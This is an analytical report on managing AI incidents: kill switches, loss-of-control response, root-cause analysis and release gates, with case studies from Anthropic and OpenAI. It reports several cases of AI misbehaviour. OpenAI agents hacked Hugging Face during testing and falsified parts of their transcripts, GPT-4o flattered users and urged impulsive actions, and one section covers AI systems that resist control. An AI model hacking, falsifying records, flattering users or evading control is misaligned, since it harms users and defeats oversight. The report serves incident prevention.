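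Critics also object that the proposals are vague. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argues that it remains dangerously unclear who would use the switch, what it would turn off and when that would be justified. Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, writes that experts are still considering what an emergency stop would involve. A Washington Examiner opinion article, *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), argues that a switch would cause the disaster it is meant to prevent. That seems overstated, but a single command that can disable a model used by hospitals and banks would attract attackers.

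Technical proposals are meant to make the stop harder to evade. Axios describes a 2024 plan from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, for AI chips that run only with valid authorisation. An AI system that had escaped its developer's servers would still need authorised chips. The think tank acknowledges that current versions of the technology would need to be harder to bypass, and that countries with access to the chips would have to coordinate.

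A tested shutdown procedure is worth requiring, because a developer that cannot switch off its own model has few other options. But it is not enough by itself, because shutting down a model does not refund payments, recall public weights or give customers another service, and it works only if someone notices the problem in time.

### Severe loss of control

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) covers much worse events, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. It proposes different responses depending on whether the loss of control is accidental or the system is working against people.

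An accident might involve many automated systems reacting to one another faster than people can follow. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers in that case, similar to the rules that halt trading when a stock market falls too fast. For a system that resists control, Gruetzemacher instead recommends a planned series of increasingly severe measures, each with proper authorisation, because such a system can adapt to people's responses.

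In both cases, containment comes first and removal of the threat second. If people lift the restrictions before removing the threat, they face the same danger again. The most drastic measures, such as cutting power over a wide area, could themselves cause catastrophic harm. Gruetzemacher therefore wants governments to invest in backup supplies of food, medicine and electricity, partly because leaders will be more willing to order a shutdown if people can survive it.

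The framework is conceptual, and nobody has tested it on a real event of this kind. It also leaves out detection and assumes a response can work even when detection is poor, which seems optimistic after the four days at OpenAI. Circuit breakers are the most practical part, since organisations can install them now. The bank could, for example, automatically suspend its agent's payment key after ten payments in a minute.

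## Root-cause analysis

Containment and rollback can stop the harm without revealing its cause. Until the bank knows why its chatbot went wrong, it may release the same fault again with the next prompt. Root-cause analysis is an investigation into what caused an incident and what changes would prevent it from happening again. The method started in high-reliability industries, and most health systems now require it after serious incidents, according to *Hospital managers’ experiences of conducting a root cause analysis*. Much of the evidence on how well it works therefore comes from hospitals.

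An inquiry has to separate four things that people often run together. The Claude Code caching bug of spring 2026 had all of them:

| Part | Meaning | In the caching bug |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The event that starts the failure | A user returned to a session that had been idle for over an hour |
| Underlying defect | The fault that the trigger sets off | The code cleared old reasoning at every later turn instead of once |
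| Contributing conditions | Circumstances that made the failure possible or worse | A message sent while the assistant was using a tool counted as a new turn, so the assistant lost its current reasoning too |
| Reason nobody caught it | The gap in tests or monitoring | Only stale sessions had the fault, and two unrelated experiments hid it from staff |

*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes an agent system whose operators use a similar scheme. They look for a trigger, an "amplifier" that spread the failure and a "concealer" that hid it. They must also explain why the failure didn't happen earlier, which is useful because a defect can lie dormant for months. They must complete the analysis before any fix, which is sensible as long as someone has already contained the harm. Between April 9 and June 2, 2026, the system had 22 incidents during which every automated indicator stayed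 green for a time.

### The objection to a single root cause

Many safety researchers dislike the term "root cause". In *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998), the physician Richard Cook argues that attributing an accident to a root cause is "fundamentally wrong", because an overt failure requires several faults. Kitchen Soap's *Each necessary but only jointly sufficient* (2012) applies this to software. It also suggests that engineers settle for one cause because they find their own failures uncomfortable, they want the inquiry to end, and hindsight makes the cause look simple.

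Hospitals have long struggled with root-cause analysis. *It's time to step it up* reports that teams tend to stop at the first cause they find, such as a nurse who skipped a procedure. It cites a review of 302 analyses in which most recommendations were for training, process changes or reminders of existing policy, all of which the reviewers considered weak. *The process and perspective of serious incident investigations* reports that investigators in mental health services rarely find root causes.

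The objection applies more to the practice than to the definition. *Quality review of an adverse incident reporting system and root cause analysis* gives a common definition of a root cause as the element that, if corrected, would prevent similar incidents. An incident can have several such elements. The bank should therefore list every condition it could have changed, then choose which to remove based on how reliable each fix is and how many other failures it would prevent. A reminder to be careful with prompts is a poor fix compared with software that blocks any estimate without its warning, because the software still works after everyone has forgotten the incident.

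The inquiry still has to stop somewhere. It can reasonably stop when the only remaining conditions the incident depended on are ones that neither the bank nor its supplier could change, such as the customer owning a phone.

### Three changes in one week

In a harder version of the complaint about irregular income, the bank changes three things in one week. On Monday, it limits the chatbot's answers to 100 words. On Wednesday, it cuts the number of passages the search software retrieves for each question from five to three to save money. On Friday, it installs a calculator with new interest rates. The following Tuesday, a loan officer reports that several self-employed customers never got the warning about irregular income.

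The investigators start by establishing the timeline from the audit trail and the snapshot that the bank took before it changed anything. The date of the first complaint doesn't reliably show when the problem began, so they use the saved conversations to plot the daily share of answers without the warning. That share was about 1% until Wednesday morning and about 24% afterwards, so Friday's calculator can't have started the problem.

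Next they list every change before the onset, including changes made by others. The supplier may have updated its serving software, an employee may have edited a policy in the index, or an advertisement may have brought in more freelancers. The list should go back further than a week, in case a recent change triggered an older defect. In this example, they find only the bank's own three changes.

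They then replay 40 of the affected questions, all from self-employed customers, ten times on each version. The old version leaves out the warning in 4 of 400 answers and the new one in 96, so the fault is real and they can reproduce it.

To find out which change is responsible, they vary one part at a time:

| Prompt | Passages | Calculator | Answers without the warning, of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
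| Old | Five | Old | 4 |
| New | Five | Old | 7 |
| Old | Three | Old | 9 |
| Old | Five | New | 5 |
| New | Three | Old | 94 |
| New | Five | New | 8 |
| Old | Three | New | 7 |
| New | Three | New | 96 |

An engineer who added each change by itself to the old version would have seen 7, 9 and 5 failures and concluded that all three changes were harmless. But undoing each change by itself in the new version shows that restoring either the old prompt or the five passages nearly removes the fault. An engineer who relied only on the timeline would have blamed Wednesday's change alone.

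To find which changes between two versions caused a fault, investigators should test both versions as they are, then add each change alone to the old version and remove each change alone from the new one. With three changes, this covers all eight combinations. Ten changes require 22 tests, compared with 1,024 for every combination. This is a sensible place to start, although it can miss the cause if several different pairs of changes can each produce the fault.

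For some questions, the search software ranks the policy on irregular income fourth or fifth, so the policy no longer reaches the model when only three passages are passed on. Under the old prompt, the chatbot could still give the warning because it had learned to do so from the fine-tuning transcripts. Under the 100-word limit, it used only what was in the passages and left the warning out.

That explanation fits the results, but the investigators came up with it after seeing them, so they test it on new cases. If it is right, other warnings from low-ranked passages should disappear too. They write 100 questions about flats with short leases, where the relevant policy usually ranks fourth, and 100 about buying at auction, where it ranks first. Only the lease warnings should disappear. If the auction warnings disappear as well, the explanation is wrong or incomplete.

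Wednesday's change was the trigger, and Monday's word limit was a contributing condition. The underlying defect was that a compulsory warning depended on a search ranking. The bank missed this defect because it had tested Wednesday's change with the previous week's prompt. The best fix is to have the software add compulsory warnings itself. Adding a sentence about irregular income to the prompt would satisfy the loan officer but leave buyers of short leases without their warning.

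Finally, the bank adds both sets of questions to its release gate as a permanent test. It should run the test on the faulty version first, because a test that passes there doesn't detect the fault.

### Comparing rates

The investigators would have learned very little from replaying a complaint once. If the faulty version leaves out the warning 24% of the time, a single replay will include it 76% of the time. Even five replays will all include it about 25% of the time, since $0.76^5$ is about 0.25.

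Comparing a replay with the original complaint is also misleading. Every complaint is about an answer that failed, so the original failure rate is 100%. Suppose that on replay, the chatbot fails on 24% of the same questions, whether or not it has been rolled back. An engineer who replays them only after a rollback would see the failure rate drop from 100% to 24% and wrongly credit the rollback. Investigators have to rerun both versions on the same questions and compare their failure rates.

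The number of runs depends mainly on how far apart the rates are. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs roughly

$$n\approx 7.84\times\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Distinguishing a rate of 1% from one of 24% takes about 30 answers per version, while distinguishing 2% from 4% takes about 1,140. As in release tests, repeated runs of one question provide less evidence than the same number of runs on different questions.

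Companies that run large websites automate part of root-cause analysis with software that locates the failed component and traces how the failure spread. These tools do not yet work well on language models. In *Beyond Microservices*, Scheinert, Becker and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced faults into a system serving a language model and found that existing tools did not generalise to it.

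### Anthropic's three faults of 2025

Anthropic's investigation of Claude's poor answers in August and September 2025 was harder than the bank's, because three separate infrastructure faults overlapped.

| Fault | Introduced | Requests affected | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers meant for much longer inputs | August 5 | 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4, rising to 16% in the worst hour, on August 31 | Corrected routing from September 4 |
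| A wrong setting made very unlikely tokens probable | August 25 | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until August 28, Sonnet 4 until September 2; no share given | Rolled back on September 2 |
| New code exposed a compiler bug in choosing tokens | August 25 or 26 (the post-mortem gives both) | Haiku 3.5, and possibly some of Sonnet 4 and Opus 3; no share given | Rolled back for Haiku 3.5 on September 4 and Opus 3 on September 12 |

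The share of requests understates how many people the routing fault affected. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Even at a steady rate of 0.8%, someone who sends 45 messages has about a 30% chance of at least one bad reply. The routing was also "sticky", meaning later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users were affected much more than others. Customers who used Claude through other companies' clouds were mostly unaffected. The misrouted share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

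Complaints spiked on August 29, the day a load-balancing change made the routing fault worse. Anthropic did not immediately connect the spike to the change, and admits that it had no clear way to link reports to its recent changes. A dated list of changes would have helped, but it could also have misled the company, because undoing the load-balancing change would have ended the spike and left the original defect from August 5 in place.

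The compiler bug illustrates the objection to assuming a single cause. Part of the software calculated token probabilities with 16-bit numbers while other steps used 32-bit ones, so they sometimes ranked different tokens as the most probable, and the most probable token could be dropped from the selection. Anthropic noticed the symptom in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August 2025, its engineers corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the root cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug that sometimes made a fast, approximate routine for finding the most probable tokens return completely wrong results.

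That bug was difficult to reproduce. It appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and it changed when engineers switched on their debugging tools. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic eventually switched to an exact routine, which was slightly less efficient.

The company's evaluations missed these faults, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and still gets the final answer right. The evaluations were also noisy, and each fault caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the reports looked like random variation. Privacy rules slowed the inquiry further by limiting engineers' access to conversations, especially ones that users had not submitted as feedback. As a result, engineers often could not examine the exchanges they needed to reproduce a fault.

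Afterwards, Anthropic added tests for unexpected characters to its release process and developed evaluations that better distinguish working from broken software. It also promised to run quality evaluations continuously on live systems and to build tools for investigating user feedback while protecting privacy. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), marks the incident as resolved on September 17, although according to the post-mortem, the routing fix was still being rolled out on Amazon's cloud.

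### The Claude Code inquiry of 2026

Seven months later, Anthropic published a comparably detailed post-mortem on Claude Code. This time it could immediately rule out its API and serving software, because the faults were in the product built on them. But its evaluations and its staff's own use again failed to reproduce the complaints at first. This was a different failure, since the promises of 2025 had mostly concerned the serving software, but the gap between internal testing and user complaints was similar.

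One of the three causes was a deliberate decision, so no replay could have identified a broken part. Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning because long pauses made the program look frozen. Its tests had shown slightly worse results but much shorter waits, and it judged the tradeoff worthwhile. Users disagreed, and the company reversed the decision on April 7.

The caching bug caused two complaints that seemed unrelated. It made the assistant forgetful, and it also prevented the software from reusing stored text, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. Investigators who sorted complaints by symptom would have looked for two bugs.

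To find the harmful line in the system prompt, engineers removed lines one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations after each removal, a method known as ablation. Anthropic blames the line "in combination with other prompt changes", so the bank's problem with its word limit is plausible.

Anthropic also gave its automated code reviewer the change that contained the caching bug. With access to all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one bug, and the post-mortem does not give the reviewer's false-alarm rate. Anthropic's other remedies are more convincing. The company now runs broad evaluations for each model on every change to the Claude Code prompt, and has promised gradual rollouts for any change that might make the assistant less capable. More of its staff will use the same version as customers, which should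 make internal experiments less likely to hide a fault.

### Behaviour learned in training

In all these cases, engineers could restore a setting or a line of code and see whether the fault went away. They can't do that with a behavior the model learned in training. There may be no single example or reward to remove, and properly testing a suspected cause means retraining a model without it.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) divides the causes of agent incidents into features of the system, the circumstances of its use, and the agent's errors of understanding or reasoning. Investigators can usually replay the circumstances, but it is much harder to vary what a model has learned. For example, one attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot used malicious instructions hidden in an email, and investigators can test the effect of such instructions by sending an email with and without them.

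The best published example of root-cause analysis concerns a harmless fault. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, OpenAI found that ChatGPT was using the word "goblin" 175% more often than before. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company eventually traced the habit. With GPT-5.4, mentions clustered among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, or about 78 times as many per response as everywhere else.

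OpenAI then compared answers that used the creature words with answers to the same training tasks that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined. During training, goblins also became more common in answers without the Nerdy prompt, by nearly the same proportion as in answers with it. OpenAI attributes this to later training data that included the model's own answers mentioning goblins.

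This is careful work and the explanation is probably right, but OpenAI does not describe repeating the training run without the suspect reward, which would have been equivalent to restoring the bank's old prompt. A company can reasonably decline to pay for a second run to explain a habit of mentioning goblins. The case for at least a small-scale experiment would be much stronger if the habit were giving people false medical reassurance.

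The fix also came too late for the next model, GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered its training data. In its programming tool, the company suppressed the habit with an instruction in the prompt, which contained the problem more than it repaired it. *It's Never the Thing That Broke* (2026), the abstract of a QCon San Francisco talk by Vanessa Huerta Granda, warns that the system may already be different by the time people act on what they have learned from an incident.

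### The inquiry into OpenAI's agents

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face raised the same difficulty with much higher stakes. The agents involved were taking part in an internal evaluation of their cybersecurity skills, not serving customers. OpenAI invited outsiders to reconstruct what the agents had done.

For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged. From these they established a sequence of events, how the agents had worked together and the reasons the agents gave for taking part. They also found that many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake, which was a plausible contributing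 condition.

A small fraction of the relevant activity was missing from the records, and agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated. There was far too much text for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had earlier said that investigators in a full root-cause inquiry should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, they could also remove parts of that data and measure the effect. Such an inquiry could take weeks or months.

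OpenAI gave METR the transcripts and help from staff, but METR could not query the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated and locked away. OpenAI also set the investigation's questions and the dates it covered. In the forum discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, one commenter complained that these terms excluded how and why the conduct arose. The complaint is fair, because METR's work is a good account of what the agents did but cannot identify what in their training led them to do it. OpenAI's own 37-page report covers a longer period, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

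OpenAI could also redact non-public information. METR says the company removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. It also acknowledges that some of its editorial decisions reflected a worry that harsh treatment might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again.

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the incident. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of the company's poor security practices. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified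 (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

If the allegation is true, the contributing conditions include management decisions made well before July, and METR's terms did not cover those decisions. A court can compel OpenAI to produce documents that METR could only ask for. But the court mainly has to decide whether the company broke the law, and it could do that without finding out how the agents learned to behave this way. The case also gives other companies a reason to be less candid in their post-mortems, since a prosecutor may read them.

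## How the controls depend on one another

At the mortgage bank, each control relies on something another control produces. The release gate approves a numbered version from the bank's records. Rollback restores an earlier prompt because the gate's records show that the prompt passed. The duty engineer can turn off affordability estimates at once because the bank assigned that authority in advance. Investigators replay the failure from saved conversations and a snapshot, and add new test questions to the gate.

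The table shows what the bank loses if it lacks one control and keeps the rest.

| Missing control | What the other controls can no longer do |
|---|---|
| Traceability | The gate can't confirm that the version it tested is the one that went live. Containment has to cover every customer, because nobody knows who got the faulty version. Rollback has no list of parts to restore, and investigators have only complaints and memory |
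| Release gate | Rollback can restore an old version, but without evidence that it worked. Investigators can write new tests, but nothing makes the next release pass them |
| Monitoring and incident declaration | Nobody starts containment or rollback, and the logs may expire before anyone investigates |
| Containment, with a named person who can order it | Alarms go off, but the harm continues until someone finds a manager or completes a rollback |
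| Rollback | Containment has to last until engineers write a fix, which puts pressure on the gate to approve it quickly |
| Root-cause analysis | The gate keeps the same gap in its tests, and nobody knows whether the earlier version has the fault too |

To restore service within an hour, the bank needs an alarm, someone with the authority to act, a record of the previous version and a working copy of it. If each is available 90% of the time, independently of the others, all four are available together only 66% of the time ($0.9^4$).

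Using several controls to check for the same faults helps most when the controls miss different ones. If the gate, the canary release and the monitoring each miss one fault in ten, and their misses are independent, only one fault in a thousand should get past all three. But if all three rely on customers' ratings, a fault that customers like can get past all of them. Something close to this happened at OpenAI in April 2025.

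### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million users a week. An update made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Their New York Times article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

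OpenAI published two accounts within a week of starting the rollback. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, is brief. Most of the details below come from the second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), dated May 2.

| Date | Event | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Automated tests generally looked good, but no release test tracked sycophancy | Test missing |
| Before release | A small number of users tried the update and seemed to like it | Trial failed: its measures could not reveal the fault |
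| Before release | Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off | Human review worked |
| Before release | OpenAI approved the update because trial users had responded well | Gate failed |
| April 24–25 | The update went out to all users within two days | Staged rollout failed: it ended before the fault was clear |
| April 25–27 | OpenAI monitored usage and feedback, and by Sunday recognised the problem | Detection worked, but only after full release |
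| Late on April 27 | OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm | Containment worked in part |
| April 28–29 | OpenAI restored an earlier GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours | Rollback worked, but the earlier version had a milder form of the fault |
| By May 2 | OpenAI named likely causes and promised changes | Root-cause analysis worked in part |

### Why the gate let it through

OpenAI had a release gate, but only some kinds of problems could block a release. The blocking safety tests mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block releases. Its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but the release process did not yet include that work. The gate therefore had no test or threshold for sycophancy.

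The user trial was also weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI judges its trials partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had added a training reward based on the same kind of rating. If people tend to reward flattery, training produces more of it, and the more flattering model then gets high ratings in the trial. A longer trial with the same measures would probably have made the company more confident in a bad update. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, trial users were also more likely to return to the updated version daily.

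The accounts differ on how clear the experts' warning was. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. If the employees are right, the experts had identified sycophancy as the problem and managers overruled them.

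OpenAI later called the launch "the wrong call", though there was a reasonable case for it. A company that lets every vague doubt stop a release will release very little, and the quantitative results supported this one. But testers could have investigated this doubt in an afternoon by giving the old and new versions the same fifty bad business ideas and comparing the replies.

### The version that OpenAI restored

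The rollback returned users to a version from late March. OpenAI described that version's behaviour as more balanced, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and the March version was one of them. OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

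The March version had passed a release gate that did not test for sycophancy, so its approval was no evidence that it wasn't sycophantic. OpenAI was still right to restore it first, because it was available and better than the April version. OpenAI could then have run a new sycophancy test on older versions and weighed any reduction in sycophancy against the abilities lost by using an older model.

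Monitoring had a similar gap, because the company was not searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress at the time. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalised and three who died. The article does not attribute these cases to the April update.

### Causes and promises

In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback. In its second, it added that the update combined several changes, including the new feedback reward, better use of memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial alone, but together they may have weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The bank's word limit and reduced search results likewise did serious damage only in combination. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report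 retraining the model without each change, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

The company promised to:

- test for sycophancy before release
- let behaviour problems block a launch even when the numbers look good
- give hands-on testing more weight
- try some updates on volunteers first
- improve its automated tests and user trials
- announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations

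### What OpenAI did afterwards

OpenAI kept the first promise with GPT-5. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes scoring replies for sycophancy and using the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early trials with real users, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

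A model trained against a score may learn to satisfy the scorer without improving as much as the score suggests, so outside evidence is useful. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that psychiatrists at Stanford and the non-profit Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, but GPT-5 could not detect harmful patterns over long conversations.

Later system cards make progress on sycophancy harder to follow. Neither OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) nor the August update card, *GPT-5.6* (2026), has a section on it. They instead report results on mental health and emotional reliance, which OpenAI had added to its standard pre-release review by the time of GPT-5.1. OpenAI may still test for sycophancy internally, but outsiders can't compare one model's sycophancy with the next's.

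The August 2026 update is also a good test of the promise to block launches. In deliberately difficult simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of replies that broke OpenAI's policy rose from 3.3% for the previous model to 9.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI released it anyway because online experiments had shown no increase in undesirable responses, and said it would investigate the discrepancy.

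As in April 2025, one kind of test gave a warning and a trial with real users gave reassurance. The trial was better evidence this time because the company looked for the harmful behaviour itself as well as signs that users were happy. But conversations about self-harm are a small part of ordinary use, so a trial can easily miss a moderate increase. The decision to release may have been correct, since the May version had done worse, at 14.8%. But without a published threshold, readers cannot tell what result would have blocked the release.

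OpenAI has also improved its tests. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, it took recent conversations with identifying details removed, had the new model write the final reply to each, and labelled the replies automatically. OpenAI can use these labels to estimate before release how common a known problem will be, although usage changes over time and the original conditions are hard to reconstruct. The method would catch sycophancy only if sycophancy were one of the labels. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before staff can use it.

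OpenAI has a mixed record of communicating model changes. Its *Model Release Notes* entry for April 25, 2025 called the changes to GPT-4o's responses "subtle" and listed no limitations. The company now announces changes as small as fewer teaser phrases at the end of replies, but its entries for the February, March and May 2026 updates to its Instant models still list no known limitations.

### Similar faults since

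In June 2025, OpenAI deployed a version of its o4-mini model that was meant only to improve the length of replies. It rolled the version back less than a week later because automated monitoring had detected more flagged content. Having both monitoring and rollback allowed OpenAI to act without waiting for a public outcry.

In November 2025, users were again the first to report a problem, complaining that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. Their complaints led OpenAI to check the model's verbal habits and eventually trace its frequent mentions of goblins to a training reward. The sycophancy and goblin cases differed greatly in seriousness, but in both a reward had encouraged behaviour that no release test measured. OpenAI built new tools for auditing model behaviour as a result.

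A third fault began on January 10, 2026, when OpenAI deliberately shortened two of GPT-5.2's thinking-time options and accidentally shortened another, called Extended. It restored Extended 25 days later, on February 4. Catching this fault required only comparing the live setting with the intended one, not judging tone or safety.

### Rules that software can enforce

Ojewale and colleagues suggest that high-risk systems could require an approval covering a deployment before any record that the deployment is complete. They offer this as an example of what their record format allows, and the checker in their demonstration software only replays the hash chain. A fuller rule for the bank would accept a deployment $D$ only if the records include a test $T$ and an approval $A$ such that

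$$t_T<t_A<t_D\le e_A,\qquad h_T=h_A=h_D,\qquad s_D\le s_A$$

Here $t$ is the time of each record, $e_A$ is when the approval expires, $h$ is a hash of the complete configuration and the model's version name, and $s$ is the share of customers. The retrieval index changes too often to hash, so $h$ covers the rules for updating it instead.

The bank's March release of prompt 18 meets the conditions on time and share but fails the hash condition, because the test and approval records left out the temperature, the calculator and the filter. The rule would have required the bank to test and approve the whole configuration before releasing it.

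The rule's effect depends on where the bank applies it. If software checks only the log, it finds an unapproved deployment after it has reached customers. To prevent one, the server has to refuse any configuration without a valid approval. It should also repeat the check every few minutes, because an approval can expire while a version is running. A repeated check would have revealed OpenAI's shortened Extended option within minutes, unless the configuration staff approved already contained the accidental change.

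A strict rule can also block a rollback during an emergency. If prompt 17's approval had expired, the server would refuse to restore it. The bank can avoid this by allowing a rollback to any previously approved version that nobody has marked as faulty.

Software can enforce other dependencies in the same way:

- It can reject a release that does not name a tested fallback version.
- It can reject a release if nobody on duty has confirmed that day that their credentials can switch the system off.
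- It can stop a rollout if the nightly test results are missing.
- It can keep an incident open until the gate includes a test that the faulty version fails and the repaired version passes.

None of this shows that the tests cover the right cases. Prompt 18 would have satisfied the rule once its whole configuration was tested and approved, even if every test question still involved a salaried applicant. Following the rule also won't reveal a supplier's unannounced change to a hosted model, or an approver who signs without reading the results.

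The rule probably would not have stopped the GPT-4o update either, because OpenAI tested the update, considered the evidence and approved it before release. The rule is much better suited to failures like the unauthorised change to Grok's prompt in May 2025, where someone got around the review process.

It might also have helped OpenAI if the software had recorded each reviewer's objection and blocked approval until a named person answered it in writing. That person would have had to explain why the trial users' ratings outweighed the expert testers' doubts. They might have written only that users liked the new version and released it anyway, but the investigators would have known whose reasoning to examine.
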